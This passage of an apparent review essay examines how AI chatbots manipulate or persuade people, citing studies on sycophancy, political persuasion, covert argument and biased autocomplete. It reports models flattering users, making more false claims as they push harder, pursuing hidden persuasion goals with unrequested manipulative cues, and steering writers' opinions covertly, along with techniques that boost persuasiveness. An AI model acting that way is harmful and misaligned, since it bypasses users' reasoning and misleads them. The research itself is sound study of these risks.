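| Savings nudge | Yes | No, she chooses as well as before or better | No | No, she isn't harmed | Yes, but the outcome is good |

Only the false facts count as manipulation under every definition in the table, subject to some conditions. True facts can also be used to manipulate. For example, someone who doesn't want a friend to board a plane can manipulate her by telling her about recent crashes that really happened. El-Sayed and colleagues include cherry-picking among the methods that can make AI persuasion harmful. They also say that an argument in jargon the listener can't follow veers into manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. Forty facts in ten minutes is one every 15 seconds, which leaves the resident little time to consider them, let alone check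 them. But she knows the chatbot is arguing for one side, so she can discount what it tells her or ask it to slow down.

Every autocomplete suggestion has some slant, but this doesn't justify choosing a slant to change what people think. A developer might argue that the autocomplete has to suggest something, just as defenders of "nudges", small changes in how options are presented, argue that a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds to the nudge argument with the example of a man on a crowded train. He can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The developer's defence is stronger if nobody chose the slant and the developer has tried to reduce it.

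Unlike a harmful mistake, the savings nudge led the user to a choice that fits her values, so by Sharma and colleagues' definition it doesn't disempower her. But the chatbot got her to make that choice by exploiting a habit she wasn't thinking about, and it could use the same method to sell her a loan.

### Manipulation without intent

Manipulation probably doesn't require a conscious plan, even in people. If it did, current chatbots might be incapable of it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Joan is plausibly manipulating them without consciously intending to. Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate by aiming to get another person to do something and being reckless about how they do it.

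Dropping intent altogether makes the definition of manipulation too broad. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a Cardiff University blog post by the philosophers Pepp, Sterken and Michaelson, gives the example of Daniel. Another person happens to trigger his sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. That person has affected Daniel's desires without engaging his reason, but hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and her colleagues are optimistic that a revised definition could exclude Daniel's case and still include manipulative algorithms.

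One way to define manipulation without requiring intention is to replace "intended" with "non-accidental", as Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes. Klenk offers a more specific test, under which an influence is manipulative if whoever exerts it doesn't care whether it reveals reasons to the person it affects. He first called this carelessness but now calls it indifference because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "carelessness" suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many plan with great care.

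This fits the flattery case well. Training on users' approval selects replies because people like them, whether or not they give the man reason to think he was right. The idea also applies to people who use AI to influence others. A charity worker might ask a chatbot for an effective fundraising letter and unwittingly send one that works by making readers feel guilty. Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* warns that generative AI increases the risk that people with no bad intentions will manipulate others in this way.

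Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues instead that manipulation is the wrong concept for much of what algorithms do to people online, because standard accounts presuppose an intention or attitude that often can't be found. He would judge such influence directly by its effect on a person's autonomy. This is a reasonable alternative, and it would let critics make similar complaints about the flattering chatbot without calling it a manipulator.

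A test by Akbulut and colleagues shows that a chatbot given a goal can pursue it through manipulation nobody asked for. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the hidden goal of changing people's minds about public policies. When they told it to use manipulative cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When they gave it only the goal, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation, 8.8% of its replies still contained at least one, according to the AI model that rated them. A company that set a chatbot such a goal and never checked its methods would come close to fitting Baron's description of recklessness.

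### Whether a developer's incentives can replace intent

An incentive can explain why a system keeps influencing people in the same direction, as when training on approval leads a chatbot to flatter its users. That incentive distinguishes the chatbot from the stranger who affected Daniel. Outsiders can also investigate it, because a company's training methods leave records, while its private intentions may not.

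But an incentive isn't enough to show manipulation. A system may never learn to act on it, and some incentives to change beliefs are good, such as a mathematics tutor's. An incentive isn't necessary either. Carroll and colleagues note that language models can pick up manipulative phrases from novels and websites simply by learning to imitate text. The autocomplete's slant could have arisen this way. Looking only at what a developer rewarded would therefore miss part of the cause.

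A company's commercial incentives are separate from the rewards it uses in training. A company that earns more when people chat for longer has a motive to make its chatbot flattering, but it may still train the chatbot not to flatter. A company without that motive may produce a flattering one by accident.

What the developer knows seems more important than what it stands to gain. When OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it could plausibly be accused of carelessness at worst. If it had kept the update after finding that the model flattered people and learning why, it would have been choosing that influence, even if the replies were the same. On this view, incentives show where to look for manipulation, and a developer bears more responsibility as it learns what its system does.

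### Whether disclosure is enough

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface that shows users a chatbot's manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from them. Under this definition, a chatbot that announced its objective would no longer be manipulating its users.

Disclosure helps most when the person can act on the information. If the woman with the budgeting chatbot learned that it puts saving first, she could decide whether she wants that. Better still, the chatbot could ask her when she sets up the account, so that the nudge carries out her own decision. But telling the resident that the chatbot favours the flats wouldn't tell her which of its claims are false. And knowing exactly what her colleague was doing didn't protect the recovering alcoholic.

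Knowing about an influence doesn't necessarily weaken it. In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, people followed the chatbot's advice just as much after learning that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

It is also unclear what a developer would have to disclose. People may not know that an AI system is operating, how it chooses its output or how its developer trained it, and Carroll and colleagues don't think it is obvious which of these matters. Someone who saw the label "AI suggestion" on the autocomplete would know where the words came from but not how they were slanted. Secrecy is therefore more useful as a warning sign of manipulation than as a definition of it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) likewise treats secrecy as a good proxy for manipulation on average, but warns that relying on it can backfire.

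### A working definition

A definition of manipulation by AI systems has to cover open pressure as well as hidden tricks, and exclude accidents without requiring conscious intent. From here on, manipulation means influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning and is a regular result of how people built, trained or instructed the system, whether or not anyone intended it. Persuasion is the wider term for changing someone's attitude or behaviour through communication. Rational persuasion is persuasion that relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, which the person has a fair chance to weigh.

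By this definition, the false facts are manipulative, and so is flattery that a chatbot's training regularly produces. The savings nudge is also manipulative, though mildly and to the user's benefit. The true facts are manipulative only if their pace or selection keeps the resident from weighing them. The autocomplete is manipulative only if its slant affects what writers think without their considering it, which experiments can test.

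The word "exploits" is the weak point of the definition, since applying it requires a standard of good reasoning, and people disagree about when an appeal to emotion falls short of that standard. A chatbot that describes a family living in one damp room may be exploiting the resident's sympathy, or showing her what the decision is about. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, since a fitness coach may cite sound evidence about exercise and shame a client about her body in the same conversation. Researchers can't observe a person's reasoning, so they count cues such as appeals to fear. But an appeal to fear isn't always manipulative, because a smoker who asks a chatbot about lung cancer has good reason to be afraid.

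## How strongly chatbots change opinions in open argument

When a chatbot openly argues for one side, people can discount its claims. Several large experiments have measured how far people change their minds anyway. In most of them, participants rate a political statement from 0 to 100, discuss it for about ten minutes with a chatbot instructed to change their opinion, and then rate it again. The researchers compare the final ratings with those of a control group.

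### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), appeared in *Science* in December 2025. It tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in the UK, some of whom took part more than once. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted people's opinions by about 9 points.

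Conversations with a chatbot changed opinions more than a single written message did. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers' opinions by 6.1 points, while a conversation with GPT-4o moved people's opinions by about 9. With the larger GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation by 10.5.

The researchers then varied the model, its training and its instructions to find out what made a chatbot more persuasive.

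| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer release of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, openly available models | 2.3 |
| The same, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

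The two releases of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the gain between them came from OpenAI's later training of the model. The researchers' extra training worked much like training on users' approval, except that it rewarded changes of mind. A second model learned from past conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the highest-scoring one. This made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A group that wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need access to the largest models or permission from the companies that run them.

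Personalisation mattered much less than many people had feared after Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy accused of using Facebook data to target voters in 2016. In some versions the chatbot was given the person's starting opinion and reasons, and in others also their age, gender, party and other details. No version added more than 1 point. However, even a chatbot given none of this could read and answer what the person typed, so the result covers only information supplied in advance and doesn't show that replying to someone's own reasons is useless.

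Among eight sets of instructions, the most effective told the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence. It shifted people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views, both did worse than the plain instruction, although political campaigners have used them with some success.

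Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of these claims, which the researchers call information density, accounted for 44% of the variation in effects between the versions they tested, and 75% among models that commercial developers had trained.

### The cost in accuracy

An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, rated 81% of the 466,769 claims from these conversations accurate. But accuracy tended to fall when persuasion rose. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. It was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older release, which persuaded fewer people.

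Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or about seven, would be inaccurate. The average chatbot in the study made fewer than six claims per conversation, and about one of them was inaccurate.

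The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. In *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, Waldron (2026) reports that David Rand, one of the senior researchers, suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts inventing them. If he is right, a model that knows more, or stops when it runs out, could be just as persuasive and more accurate. One training method in the study raised accuracy by about 5 points without changing persuasiveness, so accuracy and persuasiveness don't always trade off. A campaign that checked only whether voters' opinions shifted would have no reason to notice whether its chatbot was accurate.

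### Candidates in three elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, tested whether chatbots could change opinions about presidential candidates, which should be harder to move than opinions about a policy most people have hardly considered. About two months before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot. The chatbot was randomly assigned to argue for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and was instructed to be respectful and stick to facts.

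Waldron reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The shift towards Harris is about four times the effect of advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

The effects were much larger elsewhere. Before the 2025 national elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both papers, also report double-digit shifts on a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Americans may have been harder to move on Trump because they had been hearing about him for a decade.

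The candidate experiments also suggest that facts help chatbots persuade. The chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policies rather than personalities, and much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Most of their claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite having the same instructions. Two campaigns using the same model in good faith would therefore mislead voters to different degrees.

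### AI against expert persuaders

If persuasion depends on how many claims someone can make in a few minutes, AI should beat even very good human persuaders, who can't type as fast. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The 6,923 people they tried to persuade chatted with either an AI system or a human and didn't learn which.

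The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had competed at world championships. The debaters chose their issues, researched them beforehand, practised on real participants and competed for bonuses of £1,000. AI was more persuasive than every group, and no individual human did better than the AI systems' average, which was 13.9 points in the first two experiments. The 19 canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations, scored 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than AI.

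The debaters then got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The researchers also handicapped the AI by making it write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters did.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
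| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

Coached debaters were much less persuasive than the unrestricted AI but about as persuasive as the restricted one. The AI's advantage in these conversations therefore seems to come from writing more and faster, not from understanding people better. Humans who relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

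The rules somewhat slowed the human persuaders. They couldn't paste in prepared text, which kept them from using AI, and they couldn't start typing until the other person had replied. A campaign worker with a file of ready-made answers might close part of the gap with the chatbot. The participants and their persuaders were also strangers, so the results don't show that a chatbot would be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

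In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, and the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with a control group, people gave 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI, over three times the increase. Giving up pennies from an unexpected bonus is a small sacrifice, so the result may not hold for persuading someone to set up a monthly payment.

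### Frontier models and campaign advertisements

The two papers from December 2025 tested models that developers have since replaced, and neither compared them directly with a real advertisement. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested newer models and compared them directly with real advertisements in two American experiments with 19,145 people. They measured the share of people who supported a policy, so their figures aren't comparable with points on a 100-point scale.

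In the first experiment, four chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. They raised support by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. When the chatbots argued against a $15 minimum wage, they moved opinion by 13.6 points. The video on that issue failed to play, so the researchers used an earlier study to estimate that it would have moved opinion by about 6 points. The chatbots had longer to persuade people, since the videos lasted a minute at most and a typical conversation ran to seven turns.

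The second experiment, in November 2025, compared Grok 4, which had also been in the first, with three newer models. Each model argued against the participant's existing view. It was told either simply to persuade or to use facts, the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* study.

| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to use facts | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
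| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

Each estimate is uncertain by several points, but Claude was also the most persuasive and Grok the least in the first experiment. The chatbots were more persuasive when they argued for the liberal side. This doesn't prove they are better at liberal arguments, because different people heard each side, and the conservatives in the sample may have been easier to persuade.

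### Why a large number of claims persuades

The drop in GPT-5's effect counts somewhat against the idea that facts are what persuade people. Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten methods of persuasion, and found that citing sources and numbers was almost unrelated to how much people changed their opinions. Urging people to act, for instance by signing a petition, was most strongly linked to larger changes, while bluntly rebutting them was linked to smaller ones. But a chatbot may suggest a petition because the person has already started to agree, and argue harder because the person hasn't.

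The comparison with human experts is stronger evidence that information matters. Across its 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted almost 90% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the number of claims, there was no clear difference between human and AI persuaders. Limiting the AI to human length and speed cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. It also lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned more than it lowered their sense of being understood. But the restriction changed length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

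Researchers have suggested three reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little weight. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Finally, a longer list may be more likely to include a point that matters to the particular person. Suppose each claim has an independent 5% chance of being such a point. With 12 claims, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. With 37 claims, it is about 85%.

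Conversation should make a chatbot more persuasive, because people can tell it what is bothering them. If a woman opposes a new tram line because her street will be closed for a year, arguments about air quality don't address her objection. Someone writing a leaflet has to guess her reason, while a chatbot can ask for it and reply a second later with six claims about road closures. The evidence that this helps is mixed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The much larger *Science* study did find an advantage for conversation, but a conversation also has room for more claims, so the advantage may not come from answering the person's own reasons.

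### Better informed or misled

Someone who changes her mind because she has learned something relevant has lost no agency. If the woman finds out that the closure will last six weeks rather than a year, her opinion fits her own values better than it did before. Under two of the three explanations, the chatbot persuades people by giving them reasons to weigh. Under the other, people treat a long list as a sign of a strong case and hardly weigh the reasons at all. A typical 14-minute conversation contains 37 claims, or about one every 23 seconds, which leaves little time to weigh them.

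People also can't rely on noticing when a chatbot misleads them. In the comparison with experts, participants were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were false. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and were just as likely to make them feel they had learned a lot. If the chatbot had invented the six-week figure, the woman would have come away with the same opinion and felt just as well informed, but she would have believed something false about her own street. Her agency in that conversation depends mostly on whether the people who built and instructed the chatbot made it tell the truth.

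### Conspiracy beliefs

Chatbots' arguments against conspiracy theories are the clearest example of AI persuasion that leaves people better informed. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was no higher two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99% of a sample of the chatbot's claims as true.

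Believers in conspiracy theories often know details that a sceptical friend has never heard of, such as the temperature at which steel melts, and a model can respond to each one. The responses seem to matter more than who gives them. Waldron describes a later study in which the chatbot's arguments also reduced belief when people thought they were talking to a human expert. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, have since applied the approach to theories about events that are still developing.

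The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for conspiracy theories and found that people were not inherently less susceptible to misleading AI than to informative AI. Debunking, however, produced more of the large changes in belief and strongly affected the mock social media posts that participants wrote, which promotion hardly affected. A later correction undid the effect of promotion. One of the models, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

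Telling a model to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. This is compatible with the finding that making up facts didn't help a chatbot argue about ordinary politics. Plenty of facts can be used to argue for or against a higher minimum wage, but hardly any support the claim that the moon landing was faked. Requiring accuracy therefore protects people much better against plainly false claims than against a one-sided selection of true ones.

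### Weakening a view more easily than strengthening it

In the American election experiment, the chatbots were better at persuading a candidate's opponents than existing supporters. This is probably partly because someone who already rates a candidate at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points. But *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a study of 1,968 people, found a similar imbalance in GPT-4's effect on people's confidence in their views. GPT-4 tried either to strengthen or to weaken their views on issues such as housing and immigration. Attempts to weaken the views reduced people's confidence in them for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen them had no detectable effect.

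This fits the experiments on quarrels, in which criticism seemed to explain part of the difference between people who talked to an endorsing chatbot and those who talked to a critical one. Conspiracy theories are an exception. Chatbots could raise belief in them, perhaps because many participants had never heard the case for them.

Whether losing confidence in an opinion harms a person depends on how much confidence the evidence justified. Someone who became certain of their view on immigration after reading two headlines may be better off with some doubt. But a chatbot can produce fluent objections to any position, including well-founded ones, and a person who reads objections to everything she believes may stop defending views she had good reason to hold.

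### How long the effects last

Much of the movement in political opinion fades within months.

| Conversation | Time until follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on UK issues, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 1 month | 36–42% of the effect |
| US presidential candidates, Lin and colleagues | 1 month | About a third |
| AI and human experts on UK policies, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 5–10 months | 14% for AI, nothing detectable for humans |
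| Conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues (2024) | 2 months | Nearly all |

In the comparison with experts, AI's initial effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared about four and a half months later, when the researchers gave people another £1. Still, a 1.9-point effect from one conversation up to ten months earlier is hard to dismiss as people giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

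Reductions in conspiracy beliefs may have lasted because people seldom hear new arguments for them, whereas people who follow the news keep hearing both sides of a dispute about tax. Changes in moral judgements may also last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that people's judgements moved in the direction a chatbot had argued for, and that the change was at least as large two weeks later. But only about 50 people took part, and the two-week result barely reached statistical significance.

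A campaign could talk to people again as the effect fades, but nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated open arguments accumulate. The closest evidence is discouraging for campaigners. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that one open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of covert argument shifted support by only about 1 percentage point.

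### From paid conversations to ordinary life

Almost everyone in these experiments was a paid volunteer who discussed a topic the researchers had chosen. Outside a survey, a person with no interest in water regulation can end the chat, and someone who cares about it will also hear from newspapers, colleagues and the other side. In the experiments on candidates, people stayed even though they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as a Nature Asia press release (2025) notes.

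In the survey by Chen and colleagues, one short video advertisement raised support for a policy on tuition fees by 13.5 percentage points, whereas Vargiu and Nai put the effect of real political advertising on vote choices at less than one point. The comparison isn't exact, because votes are harder to change than opinions on tuition fees. But if a survey exaggerates the effect of an advertisement, it probably exaggerates the effect of a chatbot too. The finding that chatbots persuade more than advertisements is therefore more believable than the size of either effect.

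A chatbot's effect on public opinion depends as much on how many people it reaches as on how persuasive it is. If a chatbot moved people by 10 points but only 2% of voters argued with it, the average shift across the electorate would be 0.2 points. An advertisement that moved its viewers by half a point and reached 60% of voters would have a larger effect, an average shift of 0.3 points. Chatbots could have more effect than the advertisement if many more people discussed politics with the assistants they already use, though those assistants don't normally have instructions to take a side.

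Public dislike of chatbots could also keep campaigns that use them from reaching people. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to name an issue they cared about and imagine that a campaign on the opposing side wanted to talk to them. On a seven-point scale, people rated contact from a chatbot more than half a point less acceptable than contact from a human, and thought worse of the organisation behind it. They also rated the chatbot 0.2 to 0.3 points higher as a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. When the stated aim was to persuade rather than inform, the threat rating rose by 0.8 to 0.9 points for both humans and chatbots.

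Yet people were no less willing to take part when the campaigner was a chatbot, though they were lukewarm about both. Similarly, in Musso and Kappes's investment experiments, people preferred human advisers but followed the AI just as much. Saying yes to an imaginary invitation takes no effort, however, and a difference might appear with real invitations.

Distrust of a particular chatbot may protect people from persuasion more than a general dislike of AI does. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued against people's economic misconceptions and was less persuasive to those who had reason to think it was politically biased. Here the distrust kept people from accepting a correction that most economists would endorse. This effect also gives a campaign with a biased chatbot a reason to hide the bias.

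## Influence that users do not notice

A company could hide a political bias by leaving almost all of its chatbot's answers unchanged and adding a sentence or two of argument when a relevant subject came up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tried this on American voters in the summer of 2026, in a field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Their subject was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The researchers expected few Americans to have firm views on it, and it fits easily into conversations about jobs, bills or automation.

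### Eight weeks of covert argument

The researchers built a chatbot service with most features of commercial products, including web search and voice. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For four weeks, all participants used the service for paid tasks, such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to it and come to trust it.

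The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for eight weeks:

- 1,422 people had a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of basic income. (For those with no view, chance decided the side.)
- 1,106 people had the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people also had the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

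The hidden instructions told the chatbot to add one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation, and only if the conversation touched on a topic such as taxes or poverty. To keep people using the service, the researchers paid everyone $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

The chatbot had fewer chances to bring up basic income than the researchers had expected. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. People the chatbot was steering towards basic income had an average of 3.0 such conversations, and people it was steering away had 1.8. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

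Covert argument moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. The covert effect was barely statistically significant, and seven weekly surveys showed no clear sign that it was building up. When the researchers treated a question about a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote, the covert effect was 1 percentage point, with a margin of error from -1.6 to +3.7 points.

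### Exposure times effect

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, which they take from the political scientist John Zaller. A person has to receive a message and then accept it. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance, because the researchers make sure that everyone receives the message. Across a whole population, if a message affects only the people who receive it,

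average effect = share of people exposed × average effect on those exposed.

The share of people who talk to a political chatbot can be tiny. Chen and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's social networks that offered people $1 to talk to one. Of the 8,253 people who saw an advertisement, only 73 (0.9%) typed at least two messages. In the researchers' survey experiment, talking to a chatbot raised support for a policy on college fees by about 5 percentage points, measured a month later. If the chatbot had the same effect on those 73 people, the average effect across everyone who saw an advertisement would be about 0.04 points (0.9% of 5).

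They also estimated that a chatbot would cost a campaign $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. But they assumed that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in the survey, and that the advertisements would work only 1% as well. If the chatbot worked less well in real life than in the survey, it could easily cost more than the advertisements.

In the field experiment, 40% of people never had a conversation about basic income. If the chatbot had no effect on them, its average effect on the other 60% was 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.057 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues estimate a slightly larger effect of 0.068 standard deviations. They divided by the 51-percentage-point increase in the share of people who encountered an argument for the assigned side, because not every mention of basic income included one.

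Limited exposure can't be the whole explanation, because both estimates are less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The open conversation was about 10.5 times as effective as eight weeks of covert argument. Limited exposure accounts for a factor of about 1.7 (1 ÷ 0.60), so the open conversation still had about 6 times the effect that the covert argument had on people who encountered it.

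Part of the remaining difference is that the covert message was shorter and less prominent. A typical covert conversation had about 54 words in sentences naming basic income, compared with 212 in the open one, and they appeared in an answer to a question about something else. Timing probably mattered too, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while a covert remark could be weeks old by the time of the survey. Among people who had given the chatbot an opportunity to make the argument within the previous 24 hours, the average covert effect was 0.099, or about 0.14 for each person who received it. These people may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the figure suggests that some of the effect had faded.

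The researchers used people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings each person would give for covert arguments. The third of people with the most predicted openings later encountered more than twice as many covert arguments as the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

### Covert argument on an assigned subject

Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a test in which people were paid to discuss social media with a chatbot. For about a week, one version of the chatbot argued that social media is good for mental health, while another gave a balanced account. Neither disclosed its instructions. The one-sided version moved opinions 0.17 standard deviations further in favour of social media than the balanced one did, about five times the covert effect on opinions about basic income. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later, and after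 nine weeks it was too small to detect.

The researchers kept both sets of instructions secret, so secrecy can't explain why this test had a larger effect. Here, everyone had a reason to raise the subject, and the chatbot could make its case at length instead of in a passing remark. The test can't separate the effects of these two advantages.

The one-sided account hardly changed people's minds about whether social media helps friends and families stay connected, which they could judge from experience. But their agreement that scientists consider social media harmful fell by 0.19 standard deviations, and about half of that drop remained eight weeks later. Few people know what scientists think without looking it up, and someone who has just heard a friendly summary of the research has little reason to check.

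### Biased autocomplete

A writing assistant can influence users' opinions through the text it suggests. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, were the first to show this effect on a public issue. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant with hidden instructions to favour one side. When they paused, it suggested a continuation, which they could accept word by word. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people without one. Their answers to a later survey also shifted towards the assistant's view. Jakesch and colleagues called this "latent persuasion", because a model that makes some views easier to express than others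 can influence people without presenting an argument to accept or reject.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers published a follow-up in *Science Advances* in March 2026, with two experiments on 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone, and another had an AI assistant that offered suggestions of about 24 words each in favour of testing. A third read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without an assistant.

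Writing with autocomplete moved people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with writing alone. Showing people a list of the arguments instead had a weaker effect, so exposure to new arguments does not fully explain the shift.

The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Its 1,097 participants had given their opinions weeks earlier, so the researchers could compare each person's views before and after. People with the biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's views did not change. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who typed "In my view" and was offered a continuation saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

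About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. Warning them about the bias made no difference. In the first experiment, about 30% of people accepted none of the suggested words, and their opinions shifted too. They weren't a random group, since they chose what to accept, but their shift suggests that reading a suggestion may be enough to influence someone. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, because the researchers measured opinions only shortly after the writing task.

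### How suggestions become a writer's own ideas

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what happens while people write. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant. They replayed each session on screen and asked what the person had been thinking at each point. They also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

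People who write alone usually pause to search their memory for something to say. In these sessions, the assistant filled that pause with a suggestion. One participant, a trained writer, said, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." After reading a suggestion, people tended to ask whether they agreed with it instead of what they thought about the subject. If they didn't object, they often accepted it, then reworded it or added an example from their own lives. By then, the idea looked like their own. Bhat and colleagues call this "reactive writing".

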